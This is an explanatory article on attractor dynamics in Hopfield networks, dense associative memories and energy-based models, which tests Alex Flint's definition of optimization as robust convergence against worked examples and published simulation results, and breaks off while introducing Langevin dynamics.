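# Attractor dynamics in Hopfield networks, energy-based models and diffusion samplers, and the definition of optimization as robust convergence

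## The definition of optimization as robust convergence

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from many different starting points and then stays in. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time according to a rule. A pendulum slowing down in air has an attractor, and so do certain artificial neural networks. Some of these networks start from a damaged or random state and move step by step to a stored pattern or to something that resembles their training data. Whether this movement counts as optimization matters to AI safety researchers, because much of their worry about advanced AI concerns systems that optimize for the wrong thing, and they disagree about what optimization is.

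In *The Ground of Optimization*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, Alex Flint proposed that a system optimizes when it moves from a broad range of starting states to a small set of end states, and does so even when disturbed. Later work that builds on the proposal includes *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), which applies it to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

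A small memory network shows why the proposal is puzzling. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) simulated a network of 400 neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, that stored eighteen random patterns in the strengths of its connections. The run started from one stored pattern with 28% of its values flipped. Each step set one neuron to the sign of the total signal from the others. The overlap between state and pattern (the share of correct neurons minus the share of wrong ones) rose from 0.44 to 1, so all 112 wrong neurons had flipped back. The network had no clean copy of the pattern while it ran, only a blend of all eighteen in its connection strengths.

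This network fits Flint's definition well, but few people would call it an agent, because it makes no plans and changes nothing outside its own 400 values. The definition may be too broad, covering systems that have little to do with optimization as safety researchers mean it. Or the network may be a weak example of what they call learned optimization or mesa-optimization, in which a trained model is itself an optimizer with its own objective.

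### States, basins and energy

Flint's simplest example, a ball in a valley, illustrates most of the terms. The state of a system is everything about it that changes while it runs. For the ball, that is its position and velocity, and for Dehghani's network, it is the 400 neuron values, which have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹²⁰. Friction slows the ball until it comes to rest at the bottom of the valley, which is the attractor. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead there. Here it includes every point inside the valley's rim, as long as the ball isn't moving fast enough to leave. If the valley floor has several hollows, the bottom of each is an attractor with its own basin, and the ridges between the hollows are the borders of the basins.

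An energy function assigns a number to each state, and the system's dynamics tend to lower that number. For a slowly rolling ball, the number can be its height. John Hopfield, who described his memory network in 1982, used the same comparison, which also appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of his Nobel Prize, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). Storing an image in the network creates a valley in an imaginary landscape, and feeding in a distorted image is like dropping a ball on a slope. The network then goes through its neurons one by one, changes a neuron's value if that would lower the energy, and stops when no single change would lower it further. By then it has often reproduced the original image.

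With an energy function, we can prove that a system settles without tracing its whole path. If every change of state lowers the energy, the system can never return to a state it has left, so if it has finitely many states, it must eventually stop. This argument doesn't show which state it stops in. Dehghani stresses that this kind of convergence ends in a local minimum, a state whose energy no single change can lower, and that this minimum may not be the intended pattern or the lowest-energy state.

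A system can have basins without having an energy function. In the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) cites earlier work in which networks with asymmetric connections formed basins around their stored patterns even though they had no energy function. Pham therefore treats basins as the essential feature of a memory and energy as one way of producing them. Flint's definition of optimization doesn't refer to energy either.

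### Flint's definition and the square root of two

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that has "a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations", called the target configuration set, when it starts from any configuration in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system also "continues to exhibit this tendency" towards the same target set "despite perturbations". A configuration is a state in the sense above, and the target set corresponds to an attractor.

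Let B be the basin and T the target set, with T much smaller than B. A run that starts anywhere in B ends in T, even if a perturbation moves the state to another point in B along the way. The definition does not restrict how the system does this, and no part of the system has to represent T in advance.

Flint's worked example is a short program that computes √2 by gradient descent, which means taking repeated small steps down the slope of a function. The function is (x² − 2)², which has its minimum value, zero, at x = √2. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program's only variable is the current estimate, which starts at 1.0. On each pass the program computes the slope, stops if the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size, and otherwise subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the estimate. At 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After about 1,300 passes the estimate reaches 1.41421356.

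Suppose someone pauses the program halfway with a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and later passes bring it back down to √2. The disturbance changes the number of passes and every intermediate value, but the final answer is the same up to the program's stopping tolerance. Flint points out that this is unusual. If someone overwrote a variable that a web server was using to answer a request, the server would probably crash or return something wrong.

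Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number, but the printed code does not reach √2 from every start. From a small negative start such as −1 it converges to −√2, because (x² − 2)² has a second minimum there. From exactly 0 it returns 0, because the slope there is zero. From a start above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. The example still holds despite these faults, and they show that a basin has a boundary, which depends on the chosen target. If √2 is the only target, the basin includes every positive number below 15. Overwriting the estimate with −1 then makes the program fail, but it does no harm if both roots are in the target set.

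The definition allows a target set to have one member or several. Flint's examples with several members are a ball in a valley with several hollows, and a tree whose final shape depends on which branches someone cuts off as it grows. In Dehghani's network, a disturbance that pushes the state into the basin of another stored pattern is a failure if the target is only the pattern that Dehghani damaged, but not if the target set contains all eighteen patterns.

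Flint takes the state of the √2 program to be the physical configuration of the whole computer, not just the number x. The target set is then every configuration in which the right memory cells hold the answer, and the basin is every configuration in which a working computer is running the program. Flint defines the system this broadly to avoid studying an inert thing that something outside the system is optimizing. This makes the example look much more fragile, because a random change to the computer's memory is far more likely to break the program than to harmlessly change x. By the same rule, the system for a trained network includes its connection strengths, even though they stay fixed while the network runs.

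### Three measures

Flint grades optimizing systems on three measures. The first, robustness, is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system without changing where it ends up, and the size of disturbance it can absorb along each. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not if someone alters critical memory registers in its computer.

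Duality is the degree to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot and the vase it is moving divide cleanly in this way. Such a system may recover from almost any disturbance to the vase but fail after a tiny change to the robot.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can make it converge just as well on a different target set. Changing a few memory registers can give the robot a new destination for the vase. No comparably small change will make a ball roll reliably to a different place in its valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because it would need the same genetic change in all its cells at once to grow leaves of another shape.

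Flint does not rate the √2 program on these measures, but the ratings are easy to work out. The program divides neatly into the code and the number that the code adjusts. It is also highly retargetable, because replacing the constant 2 in memory with 3 makes the same loop converge on √3 just as reliably. So a program of a few lines resembles the robot on two of the three measures, though it is robust to a narrower range of perturbations.

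### What the definition includes and excludes

The ball in a valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. It still reaches the bottom if it is pushed or moved elsewhere in the valley, but if it is reshaped into a cube it stays where it is. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but a capable robot with the job of getting it to the bottom would lift it over. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with the lone ball near the weak end. The robot also adds new weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it, and reversing the sign of one calculation might make it carry the ball to the highest point.

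The AI alignment writer Daniel Filan used the bottle cap as an objection to earlier definitions. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, where they have far fewer possible arrangements than they would without that restriction, so a definition that considers only how special the outcome is would count the cap as an optimizer. Flint excludes it for two reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a molecule outside, nothing tends to bring it back.

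Flint excludes the satellite and the billiard table because neither returns to a target after a disturbance. If one ignores the thin air at its altitude, a satellite has no friction to drain its energy, so a nudge puts it into a neighbouring orbit and it stays there. (Later in the essay, Flint lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby states. This conflicts with the exclusion, which is the sounder of the two claims.) Billiard balls do lose energy and come to rest, but the table is flat, so one resting arrangement is as low as another. If a player moves one ball while the others are still rolling, the balls will probably stop in quite different places. Excluding the table depends on describing the outcome by where the balls stop, because "every ball at rest" is also a set of states, and no ordinary push prevents the table from reaching it.

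Flint's most developed example is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side that also contains soil and air. The target set contains every arrangement of the matter inside in which the tree has reached its full size, and the basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, including one with only a seed in the ground. Moving the soil or cutting off branches changes the final arrangement but does not stop the growth, and even a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. No part of the tree optimizes the rest. Flint considers whether DNA does and rejects the idea, because DNA can do nothing without the machinery of the cell and the whole tree, and damage to a few copies has little effect. For Flint, the question of which part is the optimizer often has no answer, and the useful question is whether the whole system converges.

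These cases support Flint's claim that optimizing systems are a narrower class than AI systems and a broader class than goal-directed agents. Flint discusses this claim alongside Eric Drexler's argument that the most economically important AI systems are not agents. A network that identifies faces in a single pass from input to output is an AI system but not an optimizing system. A robot with the goal of moving a ball somewhere is an agent, so it belongs to all three classes. Flint's example of an optimizing system that is not an agent is a tree.

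### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, found that example inadequate. Her review of the essay won a $200 prize in LessWrong's *2020 Review*, in which members reassessed that year's posts to see which had lasted. She welcomed the use of dynamical systems theory to study AI but thought Flint had claimed too much for the definition.

Kosoy's first objection is that the definition is not new. Mathematicians already use the word "attractor" for a set of states that a system approaches from a wide variety of starting conditions and stays close to after a small disturbance. Flint calls the two ideas very close, but says he had not discovered whether the theory covers attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions. Kosoy replies that it does and that such attractors are completely standard.

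She also holds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because the first half of the definition already guarantees that the state will reach the target if a disturbance leaves it inside the basin. She is right for a single disturbance and a run of unlimited length. The clause does add something when disturbances keep coming, since they may push the state away faster than it can return, and when the run has a time limit, since a late disturbance may leave too few steps for recovery. Flint comes close to the time-limited case when he addresses the fact that every physical system eventually runs down. One fix he suggests is to count a system as optimizing if it tends towards its target set up to some time T. Under that version, the disturbed state must be in the basin early enough to recover.

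Kosoy's third point bears most directly on trained networks. She asks, "What is an example of an optimizing AI system that is not agentic?" and notes that Flint offers trees, which are not AIs. She doubts that such AI systems exist. In her view, agency is roughly optimization plus learning. She agrees that dangerous systems include far more than those people design as agents, but her reason is that agency can arise without anyone designing it and is hard to avoid in a sufficiently powerful system.

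A good answer to her question would be a system that engineers built or trained for a useful purpose, that converges from a broad basin to a small target set and recovers when disturbed, and that nobody has reason to call an agent. Three families of networks are candidates.

The first is the Hopfield network, which consists of two-valued neurons with symmetric connections, meaning that any two neurons influence each other equally strongly. An engineer stores patterns in the connection strengths. When the network starts from a damaged version of one of these patterns, it settles into a stored pattern, as in Dehghani's simulation.

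An energy-based model is a neural network that assigns an energy to every possible data point, such as an image. Training lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of states the model itself produces. A procedure called Langevin dynamics generates new data by repeatedly taking a small step toward lower energy and adding a little random noise.

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove any amount of noise from data, from slight corruption to pure static. It generates an image by starting from static and removing noise step by step. According to Pham, the best generators of images, audio and video now use this method.

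In energy-based models and diffusion samplers, a person writes the loop that takes the steps, and training supplies only the function the loop calls. A single pass through either network is the same kind of computation as Flint's face recognizer, which he does not count as an optimizing system. Any convergence would come from the network and the loop together.

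## Hopfield networks and stored patterns

The Hopfield network is the easiest of the three families to analyse because a small one has few enough states to check by hand. Hopfield (1982) described it in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* as a memory that returns a whole stored item when given any sufficiently large part of that item. The mathematics came from the physics of magnets, and physicists later worked out much of what we know about how many patterns such a network can store and how much damage to a pattern it can repair.

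### The update rule and the energy function

A Hopfield network has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight wᵢⱼ for the connection between neurons i and j. To update neuron i, the network adds up the signals from all the others:

hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ, summed over every j except i.

Neuron i then takes the value +1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if hᵢ is negative, and keeps its current value if hᵢ is zero. The network updates one neuron at a time, usually in random order, until no neuron changes any more.

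The patterns enter the weights through Hebb's rule. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at once. If a stored pattern p is a list of N values pᵢ, each +1 or −1, the weight is

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ pᵢpⱼ, summed over all the stored patterns.

Two neurons that have the same value in most patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. The formula gives all the weights in one step, with no training loop. Swapping neurons i and j leaves it unchanged, so the connections are symmetric.

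Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, rewrite the update in a form that shows why it works. Apart from a small correction, the signal hᵢ equals Σ pᵢm, where the sum runs over the stored patterns p and m is the overlap between p and the current state. Each pattern therefore pushes neuron i towards its own value for that neuron with a strength equal to its overlap, so the pattern most similar to the current state pushes hardest. As neurons switch to that pattern's values, its overlap grows and it pushes harder still.

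The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over all i and j that differ.

The factor ½ corrects for the sum including each pair twice. The energy is low when neurons joined by a positive weight have the same state and neurons joined by a negative weight have opposite states.

Suppose the network updates neuron k. Only the energy terms that contain xₖ can change. Each pair that includes k appears twice, with the equal weights wₖⱼ and wⱼₖ, so these terms add up to −xₖhₖ. The signal hₖ depends only on the other neurons, so it stays the same during the update. If xₖ already has the sign of hₖ, nothing changes. If it has the opposite sign, −xₖhₖ goes from +|hₖ| to −|hₖ|, and the energy falls by 2|hₖ|. Every update that changes a neuron therefore lowers the energy. Since there are only 2ᴺ states, the network must eventually stop in a state whose energy no single flip would lower.

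The proof uses symmetry to combine the two sets of terms into −xₖhₖ. If wₖⱼ and wⱼₖ differ, the energy depends on their average, but the update uses only wₖⱼ, which can have the opposite sign. For example, take two neurons with w₁₂ = +1, so that neuron 1 takes the sign of neuron 2, and w₂₁ = −1, so that neuron 2 takes the opposite sign to neuron 1. Alternating updates from (+,+), starting with neuron 2, take the network through (+,−), (−,−) and (−,+) and back to (+,+). This cycle repeats forever, so no function of the state can decrease at every step.

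Asymmetric connections can also be useful. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, describe networks in which fast symmetric connections clean up the current pattern, then slower asymmetric ones switch the network to the next pattern in a stored cycle. The cycle as a whole attracts nearby states, so such a network could still satisfy Flint's definition with the cycle as its target set, but it lacks the guarantee that the energy proof gives.

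The proof also assumes that neurons update one at a time. If two neurons joined by a weight of +1 start at (+,−) and update simultaneously, each takes the other's old value, so they swap values at every step.

### A network of eight neurons

Let eight neurons store the patterns A = (+,+,+,+,−,−,−,−) and B = (+,+,−,−,+,+,−,−). The weight between two neurons is the product of their values in A plus the product of their values in B, and no neuron connects to itself. These weights omit the factor 1/N, which would rescale the energies but not change any update.

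Neurons 1 and 2 agree in both patterns, so their weight is 1 + 1 = 2. Neurons 1 and 7 differ in both, so their weight is −2. Neurons 1 and 3 agree in A and differ in B, so their weight is 1 − 1 = 0. Calculating the other weights the same way gives two unconnected groups, one with neurons 1, 2, 7 and 8 and the other with neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6. Within a group every weight is +2 or −2.

The group of neurons 1, 2, 7 and 8 has two stable arrangements, (+,+,−,−) and its negative (−,−,+,+). Neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6 have the same two arrangements. The network therefore has four fixed points among its 256 states, which are A, B and their negatives. In each of them, all twelve connected pairs lower the energy by 2, so the energy is −24.

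Flipping neuron 1 in pattern A changes the energy of each of its three connected pairs from −2 to +2, which raises the total energy to −12. The signal to neuron 1 is +6, so its next update restores it. Until then, no other neuron flips, because each of the others in its group still receives two signals in favour of its current value and one against. The network therefore returns to A whatever the order of the updates.

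Flipping neurons 1 and 2 together gives (−,−,+,+,−,−,−,−), with an energy of −8. Neurons 1, 2, 7 and 8 now each receive one signal in favour of their value and two against, so whichever of them updates first will change. If it is neuron 1 or 2, the network goes back to A. If it is neuron 7 or 8, the others in the group follow and the network ends in (−,−,+,+,−,−,+,+), the negative of B. The damaged state is two flips away from both. (If all eight neurons updated at once, these four would flip back and forth forever.)

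If one neuron in each group is flipped, such as 1 and 3, the network still returns to A because each group corrects its own error. The states that always lead to A are therefore A itself, its eight single flips and sixteen of its 28 double flips, 25 states in all. Each of the other three fixed points also has 25 such states, which leaves 156 of the 256 states whose final state depends on the update order.

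Flint's basin has 25 states when the target set is A alone. When the target set consists of all four fixed points, the basin is the whole space of 256 states, and the network narrows these to four, a reduction of six bits.

### The capacity limit

Patterns A and B agree at exactly half of the neurons, so their overlap is zero and neither disturbs the other. Random patterns usually have small nonzero overlaps, so each additional pattern adds interference. When a network that stores P random patterns is in one of them, each neuron receives a push of about 1 towards its correct value, plus random interference from the other patterns with a typical size of √(P/N). The ratio P/N is called the load. With 100 patterns in 1,000 neurons, the interference is typically about 0.32 and outweighs the correct push at only about one neuron in 1,300.

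Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, estimate the capacity by requiring the push to be at least 2.576 times the typical interference. For Hopfield's network, this gives a maximum load of 1/2.576², or about 0.15. The estimate counts only the initial errors, which can cause others because each wrongly flipped neuron lowers the overlap with the stored pattern and so weakens the push on every other neuron. McGraw and Menzinger (2018), in *Bistable Gradient Networks II*, describe this as a cascade. Above a critical load, a cascade occurs even when the network starts from an undamaged pattern.

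In the 1980s, the physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used methods for disordered magnets to calculate the critical load, which is about 0.138 patterns per neuron for very large networks. Horner and Kühn report that below this limit the network settles into a state whose overlap with the stored pattern is above 0.96, so fewer than 2% of the neurons are wrong. At the limit the network suddenly loses all its patterns, not only the newest one, because they share the same weights.

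Simulations show the same collapse at a slightly higher load. McGraw and Menzinger started networks of 2,000 neurons exactly in a stored pattern and let them run. Up to a load of about 0.148, the large majority of runs kept an overlap above 0.95. As the load rose further, more runs ended with an overlap near 0.3, meaning about 35% of the neurons had changed state. The transition became sharper as the networks grew.

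Other storage rules go beyond this limit, but some lose the ability to correct errors. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (Serricchio, Bocchi et al., 2024) reviews one, the pseudo-inverse rule, which can store up to one pattern per neuron. As the load approaches that maximum, the basins shrink to nothing, and the network can keep a perfect pattern but cannot repair a damaged one. This difference is decisive for Flint's definition, because a system never moves towards a fixed point that has no basin. The paper's own rule, which adjusts the weights using the states the network settles into, keeps sizeable basins at loads well above 0.138.

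### Spurious attractors

Storing patterns creates some attractors that are not stored patterns, called spurious attractors. The negatives of A and B are examples. Flipping the sign of every neuron's state leaves every product xᵢxⱼ unchanged, so the negative of a stored pattern has the same energy as the pattern and is just as stable.

A Hopfield network can also rest in a mixture of stored patterns, even though the mixture itself was never stored. For example, three random stored patterns can be combined by giving each neuron the value that at least two of them have there. The resulting state agrees with each pattern at about three quarters of the neurons, an overlap of 0.5. The patterns push each neuron towards its present value, with a total strength of 1.5 where all three agree and 0.5 where they split two against one, so no neuron changes. A mixture of two patterns would leave a tie wherever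 they differ, which helps to explain why the most common mixtures, according to Yampolskaya and Mehta, contain an odd number of patterns.

The mixture has an energy of about −0.375 per neuron, higher than a stored pattern's −0.5. At higher loads, other spurious states appear that do not closely resemble any stored pattern, and above a load of 0.05 some of them have lower energy than the patterns. Between that load and the capacity limit, the patterns are still local minima, and the network works as a memory because it stops at a nearby minimum. A procedure that found the lowest-energy state would return the wrong answer.

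McGraw and Menzinger also started networks of 1,000 neurons from random states. At low load, most of these runs probably reached a stored pattern. As the load increased, a growing share ended in spurious states. Horner and Kühn leave open whether such states are a malfunction or allow new combinations of what the network has learnt.

Under Flint's definition, whether these runs succeed depends on the target set. The energy proof guarantees that every run ends in a local minimum, so if the target set were all the local minima, every network with symmetric weights would satisfy the definition, even one with random weights that stores nothing. The claim that a Hopfield network optimizes is informative only when the target is a stored pattern or the set of stored patterns, and whether the claim is true then depends on the size of the basins.

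### How basins shrink as the load grows

When a Hopfield network stores few patterns relative to its number of neurons, it can recover a pattern from a heavily corrupted version. McGraw and Menzinger state that recovery is almost certain if the starting overlap with the stored pattern is greater than the typical interference, √(P/N), where P is the number of patterns and N the number of neurons. Dehghani's network stores 18 patterns in 400 neurons, a load (P/N) of 0.045, so the threshold is about 0.21. Its run started at an overlap of 0.44, well above the threshold.

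Near capacity, the network must start much closer to the stored pattern to recover it. With 260 patterns in 2,000 neurons, a load of 0.13, most of McGraw and Menzinger's runs recovered if the starting overlap was above 0.5, meaning fewer than a quarter of the neurons were wrong. Below 0.5, most runs moved further away from the pattern. If Dehghani had stored 52 patterns in the same 400 neurons, which is the same load, the 28% damage would probably have prevented recovery.

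McGraw and Menzinger mainly study a variant in which each neuron also resists changing its own value. When the connections between neurons are weak, this network holds patterns with few errors up to a load of about 0.3 patterns per neuron. But the resistance keeps wrong neurons from changing as well as correct ones, so the network often corrects only some of the errors and then stops. McGraw and Menzinger compare its energy landscape to a funnel that slopes towards the pattern overall but has many small hollows. Hopfield's original network has smoother basins, and a run that enters one usually reaches the bottom.

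### Dense associative memories

In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield proposed a way to store far more patterns without giving up the basins. Write p·x for the sum of pᵢxᵢ over all the neurons, which is N times the overlap. Their energy function is

E = −Σ F(p·x), summed over the stored patterns,

where F is a function that grows quickly. With F(z) = z²/2 it is Hopfield's energy again, apart from a scale factor and a constant. With F(z) = z³ or a higher power, the valleys around the stored patterns are sharper. Networks of this kind are called dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks.

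To update a neuron, the network computes the energy with that neuron at +1 and at −1, holding the others fixed, and chooses the value with the lower energy, so no update can raise the energy. Krotov and colleagues show that for large networks this is nearly the same as setting xᵢ to the sign of Σ pᵢf(p·x), where f is the slope of F. In Hopfield's network f(z) = z, so each pattern's contribution to the sum is proportional to its overlap p·x. With a cubic energy, the contribution is proportional to the square of the overlap.

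Squaring p·x suppresses the interference from other patterns. When the state of a 400-neuron network exactly matches one stored pattern, p·x is 400 for that pattern and typically about ±20 for any other. The matching pattern's contribution is therefore about 20 times as large as that of any other pattern in Hopfield's network, and about 400 times as large in the cubic network. The cubic network's capacity grows with the square of the number of neurons. With the same safety margin of 2.576, the formula in Krotov and colleagues gives about 60 patterns for a Hopfield network of 400 neurons and about 8,000 for the cubic one.

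Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, measured this capacity in simulations of cubic networks, requiring that at least 95% of trials recover a pattern from 15% corruption. A network of 400 neurons met this criterion with up to 10,369 patterns, so the rough estimate is about right.

The gain requires more hardware or memory. A cubic energy connects neurons in threes, and 400 neurons form about 10.6 million triples, compared with 79,800 pairs. The cubic network stores more because it has more connections; by the estimates above, both networks store about 0.3 bits per connection.

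In 2017, Mete Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential function for F. According to Krotov and colleagues, the capacity is then about 2 to the power N/2, the square root of the number of possible states. For 400 neurons, that is about 10⁶⁰ patterns. The exact exponent depends on the steepness of the exponential, the model and the derivation.

Storage capacity figures usually describe patterns that stay unchanged under updates, which is a weaker property than having a large basin of attraction. In *Yet another exponential Hopfield model*, Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 neurons that preserved about 140,000 patterns almost perfectly through one update. But 22 neurons have only about 4.2 million states. About one state in thirty was therefore a stored pattern, and each pattern had 22 states one flip away, which left little room for basins.

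Albanese and colleagues also calculated how the capacity falls if the network must correct corrupted patterns in one simultaneous update of all its neurons. For 100 neurons, their formula gives a capacity of about 10²⁸ patterns if the network only has to keep them unchanged, about 10¹² if it has to recover from 20% flipped neurons, and about 340 at 30%, though the formula is strictly valid only for large networks. The capacity stays exponential in the number of neurons up to about 33% corruption. Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, summarise the result by saying that the basins shrink as the load approaches capacity but never close.

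Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version in 2021 to neurons that can take any real value. The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns:

x ← Σ p · softmax(β p·x).

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger weights. A higher β gives the largest number more of the total weight. If p·x is 3 for one pattern and 1 for another, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12 at β = 1, and 0.9997 and 0.0003 at β = 4. At high β, a single step therefore takes the state almost all the way to the best-matching pattern. The state may instead settle in a blend of several patterns if β is low. Softmax also underlies the attention mechanism of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Krotov and colleagues connect this family of energies to diffusion models.

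### Recovery from 30 to 50 percent corruption

Gaikwad also reports the most detailed recent measurements of these basins. The experiments used cubic networks with random patterns and updated one neuron at a time, for at most 60 sweeps (a sweep updates every neuron once). A trial succeeded if at least 95% of the neurons ended up matching the target. Gaikwad measured the load as the number of patterns divided by N², since capacity grows with N².

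With 15% of the neurons flipped, every trial succeeded, usually in one or two sweeps. With 30% flipped, the success rate was at least 97% at a load of 0.01. At a load of 0.02, it was 98% or more in networks of 300 to 500 neurons, but 87% with 200 neurons. The limit of the basin appears when more than 30% of the neurons are flipped. The table gives the average success rate across networks of 200, 400 and 600 neurons.

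| Neurons flipped | Load 0.005 | Load 0.01 | Load 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99% | 98% | 68% |
| 35% | 94% | 86% | 49% |
| 38% | 81% | 48% | 11% |
| 40% | 48% | 20% | 2% |
| 45% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Between 46% and 50%, at most 1% of the trials succeeded. For a network of 600 neurons, the three loads are 1,800, 3,600 and 7,200 patterns. The smallest is about twenty times what Hopfield's original network could hold.

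No network could tolerate much more than 50% damage, because a pattern with a random half of its values flipped contains no information about the original. The sharper cubic energy suppresses interference near a pattern, but it also weakens the pattern's pull from far away, which makes recovery harder as damage approaches 50%. At 40% damage the overlap is 0.2, so the correct pattern's pull is 20% of its full strength in a Hopfield network and only 4% in a cubic network.

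Success depended strongly on network size, which the averages don't show. At 38% damage and the lowest load, the success rate was 53% with 200 neurons, 88% with 400 and 100% with 600. Larger networks have more sharply defined basins because random overlaps between patterns are smaller relative to N. Success also depended on update order. In a network of 500 neurons with about 12,500 patterns and a quarter of the neurons flipped, 74% of trials succeeded when neurons updated one at a time and 32% when they all updated together.

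Random patterns are also the easiest case. Gaikwad made a third of the patterns in a 500-neuron network partly alike by copying about a quarter of their values from a single pattern. With 20% damage, success fell from 98% at 500 patterns to zero at 2,500, while the network still recovered fully random patterns every time at 12,500. Real photographs caused similar trouble. With ten small two-tone images of 1,024 pixels each, 97% to 100% of trials succeeded, even at 45% damage. With a hundred images, success was 53% at both 10% and 30% damage. Starting closer to the target didn't help, because many of the images were no longer stable. (Handwritten digits gave perfect scores throughout, but this is uninformative, since the conversion to two tones had made them nearly identical.)

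### Flint's test

Most of the experiments above disturb the state once, before the run begins. Repeated disturbances during a run are a tougher test, and Kosoy's objection to Flint's clause about perturbations does not cover them.

Gaikwad also ran this test, starting each network with 20% of its neurons wrong. In each of ten rounds, an adversary flipped a fixed share of the currently correct neurons, and the network then had one sweep to repair them. With 500 neurons and 1,250 patterns, every trial succeeded when the adversary flipped up to 12% per round, about half succeeded at 16%, and none did at 19%. With 5,000 patterns, about half succeeded at 10%. An adversary that chose the neurons hardest to repair did no more damage on average than one that chose at random among vulnerable neurons. Much of the difficulty probably lies in the first round, when flipping 16% of the correct neurons,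 on top of the 20% already wrong, brings the state close to the edge of the basin.

The state has as many dimensions as there are neurons, and the network tolerates disturbances along all of them. By Flint's measure of robustness, this is a strong result for so simple a system. The dynamics do not change the weights, however, so damage to a weight is permanent. Robustness to such damage depends on whether the network can still find its targets.

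A Hopfield network can usually still recall its patterns after losing some connections. Hopfield noted that the failure of individual devices only weakly affects the network's collective properties. Horner and Kühn explain that each connection carries a little information about every pattern, so losing some connections does not erase any one memory. In the eight-neuron network, deleting any single connection leaves the same four fixed points, and the network still corrects any single flipped neuron. For large networks, the earlier comparison of push and interference gives a rough rule: deleting a random half of the connections halves the push but reduces the interference only by a factor of √2, which has about the same effect as doubling the load. The load of Dehghani's network would rise from 0.045 to an effective 0.09, which is still below the limit, though the basins would be smaller.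 A Hopfield network therefore tolerates this kind of damage much better than Flint's robot does. However, storing too many patterns changes the weights in a way that destroys all the memories at once.

The network's duality is harder to judge. The weights can be separated from the neuron values, since the weights stay fixed while the values change. But the weights do nothing on their own, and the neurons being corrected also compute the corrections, so the network has no equivalent of the robot that acts on a separate vase.

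Hopfield's network can be retargeted, but only by changing many of its weights. Replacing one random pattern with another in Dehghani's network alters about 40,000 of the 79,800 weights, each by about half the typical size of a weight. In this respect the network is closer to Flint's tree than to the robot. A dense associative memory can keep its patterns in a separate list and compute the energy from that list. With 1,800 patterns of 600 values each, replacing one pattern changes about 300 of the 1.08 million stored values. The update rule stays the same, and the network converges on the new pattern about as robustly as it did on the old one.

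## Energy-based models and the length of the sampling run

Unlike a Hopfield network, which gets its weights from a formula, an energy-based model learns its energy function from data, often tens of thousands of images. In many published models, the low points of the learned energy do not lie where the real images are, and the sampler produces good images only if it stops at the right moment.

### From energy to probability

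The state x is now a list of real numbers, such as the colour values of an image's pixels. The Boltzmann distribution, which comes from statistical physics, turns the energy of a state into a probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible states, and dividing exp(−E(x)) by Z gives probabilities that add up to 1. A state with energy 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Nobody can compute Z for images, because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels.

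Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the training data as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. This means minimising the average of −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z over the data. The derivative of log Z is

∂ log Z/∂θ = (1/Z) ∫ −(∂E/∂θ) exp(−E) dx = −⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over the model's distribution,

where the angle brackets mean an average. The full gradient is therefore

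⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over the data − ⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over the model's distribution.

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of the model's own samples. When the two distributions match, the averages cancel and the weights stop changing.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, that start with equal energies, and A makes up three quarters of the data. The model gives each state a probability of one half, so A is more common in the data than in the model. Training lowers A's energy and raises B's until the gap is log 3, or about 1.1, when A is three times as probable as B. Without the second average, a network could reduce its loss by lowering the energy of every state by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

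Z drops out of the gradient, but the second average requires samples from the current model. As *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) points out, sampling is therefore part of training as well as the way to use the finished model.

### Langevin dynamics

The usual way to draw these samples is Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

x ← x − (ε²/2) ∇E(x) + ε z.

Here ∇E(x) is the gradient of the energy with respect to the state, z is a list of random numbers drawn anew at each step from a normal distribution with variance 1, and ε sets the step size.

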